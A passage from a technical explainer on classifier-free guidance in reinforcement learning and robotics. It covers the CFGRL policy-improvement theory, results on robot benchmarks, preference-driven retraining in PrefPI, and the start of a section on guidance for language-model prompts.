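The offline version of CFGRL works as follows:

1. Train a separate network on the recordings to estimate Q and V.
2. Label every recorded action "good" if its estimated advantage is zero or more, and "bad" otherwise.
3. Train a flow-matching policy to imitate all the recorded actions, with the situation and the label as inputs. In 10% of the examples, replace the label with a blank.
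4. To act, run ordinary guided sampling on the policy network, with "good" as the condition.

At w = 0, this gives the reference policy, which imitates the whole dataset. At w = 1, it imitates only the good actions.

The standard alternative, advantage-weighted regression, also trains by imitation but multiplies each example's loss by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and β is a constant called the temperature. With β = 0.1, an action whose advantage is higher by 1 counts e^10, or about 22,000, times as much. Frans and colleagues found that a few heavily weighted examples dominated each training batch, so the network learned little from the others. Changing β also requires retraining, whereas a single CFGRL network can run at any guidance weight. In a towel-folding test on real robots in *STEAM* (2026), plain imitation succeeded 33.3% of the time, advantage-weighted regression 73.3%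 and CFGRL 92.3%. The last two methods used the same advantage estimates.

CFGRL also doesn't need a separate network to predict whether an action is good. Frans and colleagues avoid one for much the same reasons that Ho and Salimans dropped the image classifier.

### Why the reweighted policy should earn more

If the sampler drew from the tilted distribution, CFGRL's policy would be:

new(a | s) = reference(a | s) · p(good | s, a)^w / Z(s)

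Frans and colleagues prove that a policy earns at least as much reward as the reference policy if it has the form reference · f(A) / Z. Here f is a bounded, non-negative function that never decreases as the advantage A rises, and Z is the normalising constant.

The proof begins with a single situation. By definition, the reference policy's own average advantage is zero. The new policy's average advantage is then:

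average of A under the new policy = covariance of A and f(A) / average of f(A)

The covariance and the average on the right are taken over the reference policy's actions. Because f never decreases as the advantage increases, the covariance cannot be negative, and so neither can the new policy's average advantage.

The second part extends this from one decision to a whole task. If the new policy chooses only the first action and the reference policy chooses the rest, the expected reward does not fall, because the average advantage of that first action is zero or more. The same holds if the new policy also chooses the second action, whatever situation the first one led to. We can replace the reference policy's choices one at a time in this way until the new policy chooses every action, and no replacement lowers the expected reward.

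If f never decreases, then f^w never decreases for any w ≥ 0. The theorem therefore covers every such guidance weight, provided that the chance of the label "good" rises with the advantage.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. A robot must make one choice among three actions. The label "good" marks successful attempts, so an action's chance of getting the label is its success rate.

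| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being labelled good | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| Reference policy (w = 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 24% |
| w = 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 47.5% |
| w = 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 83% |

For w = 1, the products of the first two rows are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.24, gives the probabilities in the table. For w = 3, we cube the chances first, which gives products of 0.0006, 0.0081 and 0.0729. The guided policy then takes the best action 89% of the time, although the recordings contain it only 10% of the time. The robot didn't need demonstrations that succeeded consistently, because the recordings contained some successes and the labels identified them.

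### The link to a penalty for leaving the data

Reinforcement learning often limits how far a new policy may move from the old one by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single situation, it is:

KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(a) · log(new(a) / reference(a))

The sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two policies are the same and infinite if the new policy uses an action that the reference policy never takes. In the example, it is 0.36 at w = 1 and 1.81 at w = 3.

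A common objective is to maximise the average advantage minus β times this divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(new / reference) = A/β plus a constant, so the best policy is:

new(a | s) = reference(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

This is a tilted policy with f = exp(A) and w = 1/β. Raising the guidance weight w therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, and users can do it after training.

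The correspondence is exact only if the chance of the label "good" is proportional to exp(A). With any other label, guidance solves the same kind of problem for a different reward, the logarithm of that chance. In the example, the chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, each three times the previous one, so guidance gives the increase from 10% to 30% the same weight as the increase from 30% to 90%, although the second adds three times as much to the chance of success.

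### A larger weight can be worse even in theory

The theorem compares each guided policy with the reference policy, not with a guided policy at a lower weight. For a single decision, a higher weight never reduces the average advantage. But advantages are calculated as if the reference policy made all the later decisions, and under guidance the guided policy makes them.

For example, a robot might choose between finishing a task at once, with a 50% chance of success, and preparing for a second move. After preparing, the right move always succeeds and the wrong one always fails. The reference policy chooses each option half the time and picks the right second move 40% of the time, so it succeeds in 45% of attempts. Finishing at once has the higher advantage, 0.05 against −0.05, because the reference policy so often picks the wrong second move. A guided policy rarely does, so preparing is the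 better choice for it.

Suppose the probability of the label "good" is 0.6 for finishing at once, 0.4 for preparing, 0.9 for the right second move and 0.1 for the wrong one. These probabilities rise with the advantage, as the theorem requires. The guided policy then succeeds in 64% of attempts at w = 1, 61% at w = 3 and 51% at w = 10. It always beats the reference policy, but as w rises above 1 it increasingly avoids preparing, which has become the best option. The decline is not due to estimation error, since every value in the example is exact. Preventing it would require recalculating the advantages for the improved policy.

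Frans and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also assumes true advantages and a sampler that draws exactly from the tilted policy. Guided samplers generally do not draw exactly from that policy, and the experiments estimate advantages with implicit Q-learning, which is designed to estimate the values of a near-optimal policy. Its estimate of V is therefore likely to be higher than the reference policy's average, which makes the label "good" stricter than the theorem's definition.

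Strong guidance also risks taking the policy into situations that are rare in the recordings, where both the policy network and the value estimates have to extrapolate. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that an offline policy can exploit values that are too high for unfamiliar actions, because no real experience corrects them.

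### What the offline experiments found

Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL on 17 simulated tasks. Nine came from OGBench, which covers mazes, object manipulation and puzzles, and eight came from Robomimic, which uses human demonstrations of robot manipulation. They compared it with other ways of turning the same value estimates into a policy, including advantage-weighted regression. For each task, they tried weights of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3, and they also tuned the competing methods.

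CFGRL had the highest average success rate on 11 of 17 tasks and tied for first on two more. It won or tied on all eight Robomimic tasks but lost on four of the nine OGBench tasks. Each average comes from only four random seeds, and some results vary widely. On one maze, CFGRL averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 43 points, while two competitors averaged 98%.

Amplification did not always help. The chosen weight was 1 on three of the nine OGBench tasks, 1.25 or 1.5 on another three, and 3 on the remaining three. On ExORL, a benchmark built from exploratory recordings, performance rose with the weight up to a point and then declined. Frans and colleagues suspect that such declines occur when the policy moves too far from the data.

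### A yes-or-no label should make the weight irrelevant

It is puzzling that performance changed at all, because an action in the offline experiments counts as "good" whenever its estimated advantage is zero or more. This makes p(good | s, a) either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. In the three-action example, the advantages are −0.14, 0.06 and 0.66, so only the last two actions would count as good. The ideal policy would then take the three actions with probabilities 0, 0.75 and 0.25 at every weight above zero, and succeed 45% of the time.

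Zhou and Levine's experiments help show how large the discrepancy is. They ran CFGRL alongside critic-regularised regression, which trains a policy only on actions with positive advantage. In theory, CFGRL should produce the same policy at every weight. The table gives average success rates for four groups of OGBench tasks and three groups from OCBench, a newer benchmark whose recordings resemble human demonstrations.

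| Tasks | Good actions only | CFGRL | CFGRL's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube-single | 75.7% | 84.9% | 2 |
| cube-double | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2 |
| scene | 89.9% | 92.9% | 2 |
| puzzle-3x3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3 |
| block-single | 75.1% | 77.9% | 10 |
| block-double | 55.4% | 76.5% | 15 |
| chamber-easy | 48.7% | 61.8% | 5 to 15 |

Zhou and Levine chose the weights on four seeds and then measured success on ten new ones, so a lucky choice of weight cannot explain the larger gains. The 21-point gain on block-double is much larger than the 95% intervals of ±7.2 and ±3.6, but the difference is 3 points or less on four of the seven groups.

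One explanation is that guidance moves samples towards the edge of the requested class furthest from the other class, a drift that Chidambaram and colleagues proved for perfect scores. It occurs with this kind of label, when the two classes occupy separate regions and the tilted distribution is the same at every weight. Suppose that turning a steering wheel left is bad and turning it right by up to 30 degrees is good. Guidance would push the action towards 30 degrees, although the label doesn't distinguish between right turns within that range. This helps if the advantage keeps growing with distance from the bad actions, but hurts if the best turn is 10 degrees.

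The network may also turn the yes-or-no label into a graded one. In a continuous environment, almost every situation appears only once in the recordings, so the network has to generalise from similar situations in which the same action may have received the opposite label. It then treats an action near the threshold as having perhaps a 50% chance of being good, and a clearly better action as having a 95% chance. The better action gets about twice the boost of the other at w = 1, and about 25 times at w = 5. The theorem's argument for graded labels would then apply.

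Amplification could also help simply by correcting a network that makes too little use of the label, as it does in image models. On its own, this correction would at best bring CFGRL up to the level of the policy trained only on good actions, but CFGRL clearly beat that policy on block-double. The comparison isn't quite fair, because discarding the bad actions also leaves less data to learn from, and block-double has only 30,000 recorded steps. Frans and colleagues found that one network for all labels generally worked better at high weights than separate networks, probably because the labels share what the network learns about the task.

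Success rates can't separate these explanations, but measuring the advantages of the guided actions directly would help. If the network underuses the label, raising the guidance weight would lead to fewer bad actions. The other two effects would also change which good actions the network takes.

### Labels that record how good an action is

Zhou and Levine argue that CFGRL falls short because its label discards information, treating a barely acceptable action like an excellent one. The obvious remedy is to condition on the advantage itself, but ordinary guidance then has the wrong aim. If the label is the advantage plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the user requests the value y, the tilted policy is:

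new(a | s) ∝ reference(a | s) · exp(−w · (y − A(s, a))² / (2σ²))

This favours actions whose advantage is close to y and penalises better actions as much as worse ones. The factor no longer rises with the advantage, so the theorem doesn't apply. Requesting a very high value can also fail because the training data contained no such label.

Their solution, contrastive guidance, takes the difference between two conditional predictions, one for a high value y₊ and one for a low value y₋:

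guided = unconditional + w · (conditional on y₊ − conditional on y₋)

Subtracting the two squared terms cancels A² and leaves only a term proportional to A. The tilt becomes exp(w · (y₊ − y₋) · A / σ²), which solves the KL-penalised objective with β = σ² / (w · (y₊ − y₋)). Like the rest of the theory, this is exact for finished actions but only approximate while they are still noisy.

During training, the full method also samples seven extra actions from the reference policy for every recorded situation, estimates their advantages and trains on them. Its success rate was higher than CFGRL's on block-double (91.4% against 76.5%) and chamber-easy (73.3% against 61.8%), but lower on scene (86.0% against 92.9%).

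The largest difference was on puzzle-3x3, where the new method reached 79.3% and CFGRL 1.5%. Two other methods that trained on numerical advantages also stayed below 3%, so the yes-or-no label can't be the only reason for the gap. All the methods that did well on this task used the value network to evaluate actions outside the recordings, while those that failed learned only from recorded actions. This suggests that the recordings contained too few alternatives in each situation for a policy to learn the difference between good and bad actions from labels alone.

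### Reaching goals without a value function

The clearest test of amplification uses a label that is graded from the start. In goal-conditioned imitation, the trainer takes a recorded situation and action, and uses a later situation from the same recording as the goal. The network learns to predict the action from the current situation and the goal. This requires no reward or value network, because every recording shows how to reach the situations that occur in it.

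By Bayes' rule, the trained policy is the reference policy multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal after each action:

policy(a | s, goal) ∝ reference(a | s) · p(goal | s, a)

That chance serves as p(good), and it rises with the advantage for this goal. Ordinary goal-conditioned imitation is therefore guidance at w = 1, and a higher weight should favour the actions most likely to lead to the goal. The three-action example is one such decision.

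Frans and colleagues fixed the weight at 3. They tested 17 tasks in which the policy receives exact positions, averaging over eight seeds, and 7 in which it receives camera images, averaging over four. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| antmaze-medium | 15% | 42% | 53% |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 2% | 8% | 19% |
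| pointmaze-teleport | 0% | 46% | 41% |
| visual-cube-single | 1% | 13% | 37% |
| visual-cube-double | 0% | 10% | 7% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased average success on 17 of the 24 tasks, reduced it on three and left it unchanged on four. The mean over all tasks rose from 16.6% to 22.2%. Both drops in the table are small compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 4 to 8 points on those tasks). The gains on pointmaze-giant and visual-cube-single are much larger than that variation.

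These results are stronger evidence for amplification than the offline comparison, because Frans and colleagues used one weight throughout instead of choosing the best for each task. The benefit still depends on what the policy can already do. On puzzle-4x4, success was 0% at every weight, with either positions or images. At weights other than 3, performance generally improved as the weight rose, though on some tasks it eventually declined.

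Guidance helped more when one policy chose intermediate goals and another chose the actions to reach them. With both policies guided at w = 3, the success rate rose on 15 of 17 tasks, including from 23% to 64% on humanoidmaze-medium. It stayed at zero on puzzle-4x4 and fell from 75% to 57% on pointmaze-large.

### Old actions in new proportions

Ideal guidance only multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so an action that the policy never takes in some situation still has zero probability there at every guidance weight. Ideal guidance can therefore change only how often the policy does things it could already do.

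Over a long task, reweighting can still make a policy far outperform its training data, using only actions that the reference policy already takes. Suppose a task requires the third action from the earlier example ten times in a row. The reference policy takes this action 10% of the time, so it would succeed once in ten billion attempts. At w = 1, the policy would succeed about once in 18,000 attempts, and at w = 3, it would succeed in about a third of attempts. No realistic set of recordings would contain a complete success, although every action needed for one would appear in them.

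In practice, a sampler can produce behaviour that was not in the training data. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) proved in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* that guided samples end up in the region of the requested class at any guidance weight of 1 or more, for both the deterministic and the stochastic sampler. Their proof assumes exact scores, sufficiently small steps and classes that occupy separate convex regions. It also suggests that higher weights may need smaller steps.

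Learned policies meet these conditions poorly. Their scores are estimates, and a threshold on the advantage usually leaves no gap between good and bad actions. Frans and colleagues used 16 sampling steps, and Zhou and Levine used 10, even at a weight of 15. Chidambaram and colleagues' result on score errors implies that, with estimated scores, a large enough weight can push samples outside the range of the data. These actions would be new, but neither the labels nor the theorem gives reason to expect them to be good.

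To find better actions that are missing from the recordings, a policy has to try them out. *CFG-Policy* (2026) keeps a pretrained policy fixed and trains a second one through interaction with the environment. It uses guidance to combine the two, so that the second policy can explore and steer the combination towards higher rewards. The improvement comes from this new experience as well as from reweighting the recorded actions.

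## What happens when guidance is turned up on a robot?

Most of the guided policies described so far ran in simulation. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has applied the same method to real robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that can run at any guidance weight. They found that high weights made the robot move too aggressively, and they normally run it at a weight of 1.

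### A written label for good actions

The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images, joint positions and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It first generates text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A flow-matching network then turns noise into a short sequence of joint and gripper commands, which the robot follows at 50 per second.

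A separate value network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for attempts that are likely to fail. The value is minus this number. During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues judge an action by comparing two values 50 steps apart:

advantage = value 50 steps later − value now − 50

If the network predicts that 400 steps remain and, 50 steps later, that 320 remain, the advantage is −320 + 400 − 50 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original estimate.

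The policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When a human operator steps in to correct the robot, the operator's actions always get the positive label. The text comes after the subtask and before the actions, so it can influence only the actions. The text is missing from 30% of the training examples. This condition dropout trains the network to make the two predictions that guidance needs.

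### A stricter threshold instead of a larger weight

Amin and colleagues report that high weights can push a robot's actions towards the boundary of what the policy has learned and make its motion too aggressive. Guidance in the flow-matching network also leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including the part that predicts actions as discrete tokens. The researchers therefore rely mainly on a stricter threshold during training. They evaluate at w = 1 by default and use weights of about 1.5 to 2.5 where useful.

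The bell curves from the earlier sections suggest how guidance can make a robot move aggressively. Suppose an arm's recorded speeds average 10 cm per second with a standard deviation of 2, and the movements with a positive label average 12 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Measured in standard deviations from the overall average, these are the distributions N(0, 1) and N(1, 0.5). At w = 3, the deterministic sampler produces an average of 14 cm per second, which is faster than about 98% of all the recorded movements and 92% of the positive ones. An overshoot like this gives a picture garish colours, and it may make a robot arm knock over the cup.

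The company's label probably contributes to this drift towards speed. Every extra step lowers the value, so fast actions tend to count as good, and guidance exaggerates how they differ from slow ones.

A stricter threshold can improve the policy without any extrapolation. With a yes-or-no label, the ideal policy is the same at every weight above zero, but it depends on which actions count as good. In the three-action example from the previous section, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 leaves only the third action labeled good. The ideal policy's success rate then rises from 45% to 90%, even at w = 1.

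During pretraining, Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive. During fine-tuning, they generally aimed for about 40% of the robot's own attempts. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they aimed for only about 10%, because good demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy. A stricter threshold leaves fewer positive examples to learn from, and changing the threshold requires retraining.

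The system's headline results are not evidence for amplification. On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, the full training loop more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. But between the two versions, the robots practised each task, operators corrected some attempts, and the team retrained both the value network and the policy. The default evaluation also used w = 1, and the paper doesn't report success rates across a range of weights.

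One comparison does support the label itself. On T-shirts and shorts, the policy with the label completed far more tasks per hour than policies trained on the same robot data with advantage-weighted regression or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) tried the same label on π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. One of its tests was LIBERO-plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with changes such as different camera positions or reworded instructions. With a reward like the original one, the label raised success under changed camera positions from 41.5% to 61.9%, but lowered it from 77.8% to 64.0% under changed object layouts and from 76.6% to 65.2% under reworded instructions.

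O'Mahoney and Havoutis suspect that the value network has trouble detecting failures early when the layout or language changes, because the scene still looks familiar but the correct action is different. They treat guidance as optional and did not compare weights, so the losses may come from the label alone. A label that helps on average can still favour the wrong actions in some situations, where a larger weight would probably make performance worse.

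### Amplifying the instruction

Guidance can also strengthen a robot's response to its written instruction. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a VLA that Tommoro Robotics built to use guidance this way in repetitive factory work. The model first learned from play data, which are recordings of people operating a robot without any stated task. It then learned specific tasks, with the instruction hidden in some of the training examples. Its unconditional prediction is therefore what the robot would do in a given scene without an instruction, and the guidance weight sets how strongly the instruction overrides that default behavior.

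The company found that a larger weight made the robot follow instructions more actively and often move faster, but its motion could become too aggressive when the weight was far above 1. To limit this, the sampler rescales the guided velocity to the length of the conditional velocity, much like the full rescaling of image predictions described earlier. These velocities describe how the noisy action changes during sampling, so rescaling shortens each sampling step but does not cap the arm's speed.

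The best weight differed between tasks, and on some tasks the robot did best with guidance off. *Habilis-β* attributes this to the unconditional prediction, which is hard to learn well from today's small robot datasets. In a one-hour test of packing objects from two bins into boxes on a conveyor, the system completed 124 tasks, while π0.5, trained on the same kinds of data, completed 79. Several other parts of the two systems differed, and the company published no separate result for guidance.

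### A sweep over the weight

*Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does report success rates at several guidance weights. The system combines two flow-matching networks. One predicts what the cameras will show after a candidate action, and the other generates an action conditioned on that prediction. The networks exchange their latest estimates at every sampling step, so the action and its predicted result develop together.

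The weight in this test controls how strongly the predicted view influences the action. The task was to pick up a cube in simulation and move it to a target position:

| w | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 90% | 91% | 88% | 92% | 86% |

The policy did best without amplification (w = 1), though Lee and colleagues consider it robust over the whole range. The drop at higher weights may be smaller than it looks. In their main experiment, also at w = 1, the best saved version of the policy succeeded 94% of the time, but the last three averaged only 88.7%, about the same as the sweep's results at higher weights. The sweep gives no reason to raise the weight on this task, but it is only weak evidence that doing so causes harm.

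Without the predicted view as a condition, average success on the same task fell from 88.7% to 73.7%. A condition can therefore be useful at w = 1 even when amplifying it adds nothing.

### When the condition no longer fits the situation

*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses guidance to help robots work faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks. The robot uses a diffusion policy to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out part of it and then plans again. Consecutive plans may differ, for example by approaching an object along different paths, and at high speed the switch makes the arm jerk. To prevent this, *SAIL* conditions each new plan on the unexecuted end of the old one, and guidance favours new plans that continue the old one smoothly.

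This works only while the arm is close to where the old plan put it. If a fast-moving arm has fallen 3 cm behind, the rest of the old plan starts from a place the arm has not reached, and few such combinations were in the training data. The network's conditional prediction is therefore unreliable, and guidance amplifies the error along with any useful information. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues found that guidance was most effective when the old plan lay within the unconditional distribution, meaning the policy might have produced those actions anyway.

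The sampler therefore uses guidance only while the arm follows its plan closely. If the tracking error exceeds a threshold, the guidance weight drops to 0 and the policy makes a new plan from the current observation. The whole system ran up to 4 times as fast as the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times as fast on real robots. Better motor control, slower movement during delicate steps and careful timing of commands also contributed to these speeds.

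### Towards behaviour outside the effective support

Ideal guidance can only change how often a policy does things it already does. This is a problem when a robot arm should lift an object higher than it ever has before, because no recorded movement shows that behaviour. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this limit in *PrefPI* by combining guidance with repeated retraining.

They define a policy's effective support as the set of trajectories whose probability density is at least some small threshold. A trajectory outside this set is possible but so unlikely that it may never appear in a realistic number of attempts. A user who wants that trajectory then has no example of it to select, but can still select the attempts that come closest, and the next version of the policy may come closer.

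One round of PrefPI works as follows:

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, 40 in the simulated VLA experiments and 30 or 50 on the real robot.
2. The user selects the ones they like best. In the VLA experiments, these are the top 40% of the successful attempts.
3. The policy trains on the selected attempts with a special marker in front of the instruction, and on all successful attempts so far without the marker. The marker is the condition.
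4. Guided sampling with the marker at w = 5 gives the policy for the next round.

The user doesn't have to score the attempts, demonstrate anything or write a reward function. But in the simulated VLA experiments, a measurement such as the object's greatest height replaced a person's judgement. Real users are less consistent, so these experiments tested the method with unusually clean feedback.

### Why preference should rise with the weight

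Rho and colleagues prove that, in an ideal version of the method, a higher weight never lowers the user's average satisfaction. Let U be how much the user likes a trajectory and g(U) the chance that the user selects it. If the user picks the best m of N attempts, they select a trajectory when at most m − 1 of the others are better. The chance of selection, g(U), therefore never decreases as U rises.

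By Bayes' rule, the selected trajectories follow the current policy's distribution multiplied by g(U), up to a constant. Ideal guidance raises this factor to the power w:

guided(trajectory) = current(trajectory) · g(U)^w / Z(w)

Now increase w slightly. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability changes at the rate log g(U) minus the average of log g(U) under the guided distribution. Multiplying this rate by U and averaging over the guided distribution gives the change in the average of U:

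d(average of U) / dw = covariance of U and log g(U)

Since log g(U) never decreases as U rises, the covariance cannot be negative.

In the simplest case, the user picks the better of two attempts. An attempt's chance of being picked then equals the share of the current policy's attempts that are worse. The average guided trajectory is at the 50th percentile of the current policy at a guidance weight of w = 0, the 67th at w = 1 and the 86th at w = 5. No weight can take it past the 100th, so the proof does not explain how the robot gets beyond its effective support.

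Unlike the policy-improvement theorem in the previous section, this proof also applies when comparing two guidance weights, because it treats guidance as changing the probabilities of whole trajectories at once. The real sampler, however, guides one short sequence of actions at a time, and in the simulated VLA experiments it replans every five steps. The earlier example of a robot that avoids preparing for its second move therefore still applies, and a higher weight can reduce success over a whole task.

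The proof also takes the current policy as the unconditional reference, but the method trains on successful attempts from every round. Rho and colleagues do this to preserve variety, and they rely on experiments to show that it works.

### What guidance adds to selection

Without guidance, repeated selection can stall because each round narrows the range of movements. If the heights of a robot's movements follow a bell curve and the user keeps the highest 40%, the kept movements average 0.97 standard deviations above the old mean, but their spread is only 0.56 of the old one. A policy that imitates them therefore moves by only 0.54 of the original standard deviation in the next round. If each new policy also produces a bell curve, the steps add up to about 2.2 original standard deviations, however many rounds follow.

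Guidance makes the first step larger. If we treat the kept movements as another bell curve, the deterministic sampler at w = 5 moves the average by 1.62 standard deviations in the first round. It also removes nearly all the variety, so later rounds can't depend on the spread of the latest attempts. The accumulated reference probably helps because it includes old, low movements, so the difference between the two predictions keeps pointing from the old behaviour towards the new.

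Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with the same cycle of selection and imitation run without guidance. Both methods started from the same diffusion policies and received the same number of preference labels. On three tasks where the initial policies almost never produced the wanted behaviour, the unguided cycle hardly changed the robot's behaviour, while PrefPI clearly changed it.

The result was different when the policy could already do what the user wanted. Rho and colleagues started with policies that succeeded about half the time, and they marked successful attempts as preferred. Imitation alone did as well as PrefPI overall and slightly better on two of the three tasks. Selecting good examples was therefore enough, as we would expect from the yes-or-no label in the previous section.

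### How far the behaviour moved, and at what cost

PrefPI was tested on a real robot arm, where the goal was to carry a cube higher on its way to a plate. The experiment started from a π0.5 model fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations, because the original model never succeeded at the task. After three rounds of 50 labelled trajectories, the cube's maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm.

The initial heights had a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm (27.2% of their mean), so 19.8 cm was about 3.1 standard deviations above the starting average. If the heights followed a bell curve, about one initial attempt in a thousand would have gone that high. Progress then slowed sharply, and after three more rounds the height was only 20.4 cm.

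With other preferences, the same arm cut its average completion time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds and threw the cube about 4.5 times as far. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds for all three preferences.

In simulation, the robot's behaviour shifted further outside its starting range, but its success rate also fell more. The robot raised a bowl 65.1% higher within 320 trajectories, an increase of nearly ten times the initial standard deviation, and pushed a plate 106% further within 200. The paper's introduction gives larger gains, including a rise in height from about 15 to 37 cm. Most experiments kept success above 90% in the early rounds, which produced about half of the total shift. Pushing the policy further reduced success by 20–30%.

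The worst case was LiftDetour, a simulated task in which the arm should take a longer route to an object. Success fell to roughly 30%. FDPP, a method that learns a reward from the user's preferences and then applies reinforcement learning, achieved a larger detour and a higher success rate there. But it used about twice as many attempts as PrefPI, and it changed behaviour less on the other two tasks.

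Raising the guidance weight alone could not have produced these changes, because it would have given the original policy no examples of higher movements and no new information about what the user liked. PrefPI kept the weight at 5 in the VLA experiments, and the behaviour changed because each round added new attempts, new preferences and new training. For the simulated VLA, each round had 3,000 training steps, which could update about 14% of the model's parameters.

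### Why variety in the starting policy matters

LiftDetour also had by far the least varied starting policy. Over 250 attempts, its detours averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm, or 1.1% of the mean. In the other detour experiments, the standard deviation was 6.8% of the mean in simulation and 27.2% on the real arm.

Rho and colleagues suggest two reasons why varied attempts matter. A policy that has seen many ways to do a task is more likely to stay competent when guidance leads it somewhere new. Variety also makes the difference between the selected attempts and the rest clearer. If all the detours are within a fraction of a millimetre of each other, the selected ones may differ from the rest mainly by chance, and guidance would then amplify noise.

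A direct test of the effect of variety used two starting policies for the bowl task, each trained on 100 artificial demonstrations. Heights averaged 15 cm in both sets, but ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and only from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After PrefPI, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, while the other reached about 20 cm with roughly 50% success.

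This is the best evidence for the explanation, because only the range of heights differed. It covers just one task and three random seeds, but it suggests that someone who expects to steer a robot later could benefit from collecting varied demonstrations at the start, even if a narrower set would teach the original task just as well.

### Guiding between two policies

PrefPI goes past the conditional prediction and relies on retraining to make the new behaviour dependable. *CFG-Policy* uses the same formula with weights between 0 and 1, so it mixes two policies instead of amplifying the difference between them. One policy explores, which means that it tries varied actions, and the other exploits, which means that it repeats what has earned rewards:

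guided = exploring + w · (exploiting − exploring)

With a weight w near 1, the robot mostly repeats what works, and a lower weight leaves more room for new attempts. When a robot learns from scratch, the exploring policy stays fixed and the exploiting one learns from rewards. This prevents a common problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy settles on the first successful behaviour and stops trying alternatives. After training, setting w = 1 leaves only the exploiting policy. With a pretrained robot model, the exploiting policy stays fixed and the exploring one learns.

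Mixing the predictions during sampling lets both policies influence the same noisy action from the start. If one policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the sampler can settle on one side, whereas the average of their two finished actions would head straight for the obstacle. On a simulated running task, a learning method called QVPO achieved an average return of 11,166 by itself and 12,990 with *CFG-Policy*. Averaging finished actions, with 80% of the weight on the exploiting policy, gave only 4,078.

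The gains on simulated manipulation tasks varied. With π0, the predecessor of π0.5, as the starting model, success at picking up and adjusting a bottle rose from 82.81% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 98.44%. With π0.5 as the starting model, success at picking up two bottles rose only from 12.50% to 15.62%. All the published percentages are consistent with 64 trials per task. If so, the second gain was from eight successes to ten.

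The best weight again varied considerably between tasks. *CFG-Policy* includes a rule that adjusts the weight during training. On the running task, this rule did better than fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.98, but tuning the weight separately for each task could still beat it.

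## Does guidance make language models follow instructions better?

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied guidance to the logits before this last step:

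guided logit = logit without prompt + w · (logit with prompt − logit without prompt)

The network runs twice per token, once with the prompt and the reply so far, and once with only the reply so far. An ordinary language model can make this second, unconditional prediction without the condition dropout that image models need, because training on excerpts of limited length lets it continue a text without seeing the beginning.

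The baseline can be another prompt, called a negative prompt, instead of an empty one. Guidance then amplifies whatever distinguishes the two prompts. The formula also works for other kinds of token. In *GATS*, Żołna, Cabi and colleagues (2024) applied it to the action tokens of simulated robots that follow written instructions, and success rates rose by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points at w = 1.5.

### A three-token example

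Suppose that the prompt contains an instruction to sound enthusiastic, and that the vocabulary has only three possible first words:

| | "The" | "Wow" | "Yippee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the prompt | 3 | 0 | −5 |
| Logit with the prompt (w = 1) | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Guided logit at w = 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Probability without the prompt | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Probability at w = 1 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
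| Probability at w = 2 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Probability at w = 3 | 1.3% | 26.5% | 72.1% |

At w = 2, the exponentials of the guided logits are 20.1, 54.6 and 20.1. Dividing each by their sum, 94.8, gives the probabilities in the table. An enthusiastic opening is now the most likely, up from a probability of about a quarter at w = 1.

For a single token, these probabilities are exactly the tilted distribution, which guided diffusion samplers generally miss, but this is not true for a whole reply. In a simple example, replies have two words, with two choices for each, and all four replies are equally likely without the prompt. With the prompt, the first words A and B remain equally likely, but A makes one second word certain, while B leaves both equally likely. At w = 2, the tilted distribution over whole replies starts with A 67% of the time. Guidance applied token by token starts with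 A only 50% of the time, because the prompt doesn't change the first word's probabilities and so there is no difference to amplify.

### Why unlikely tokens can win

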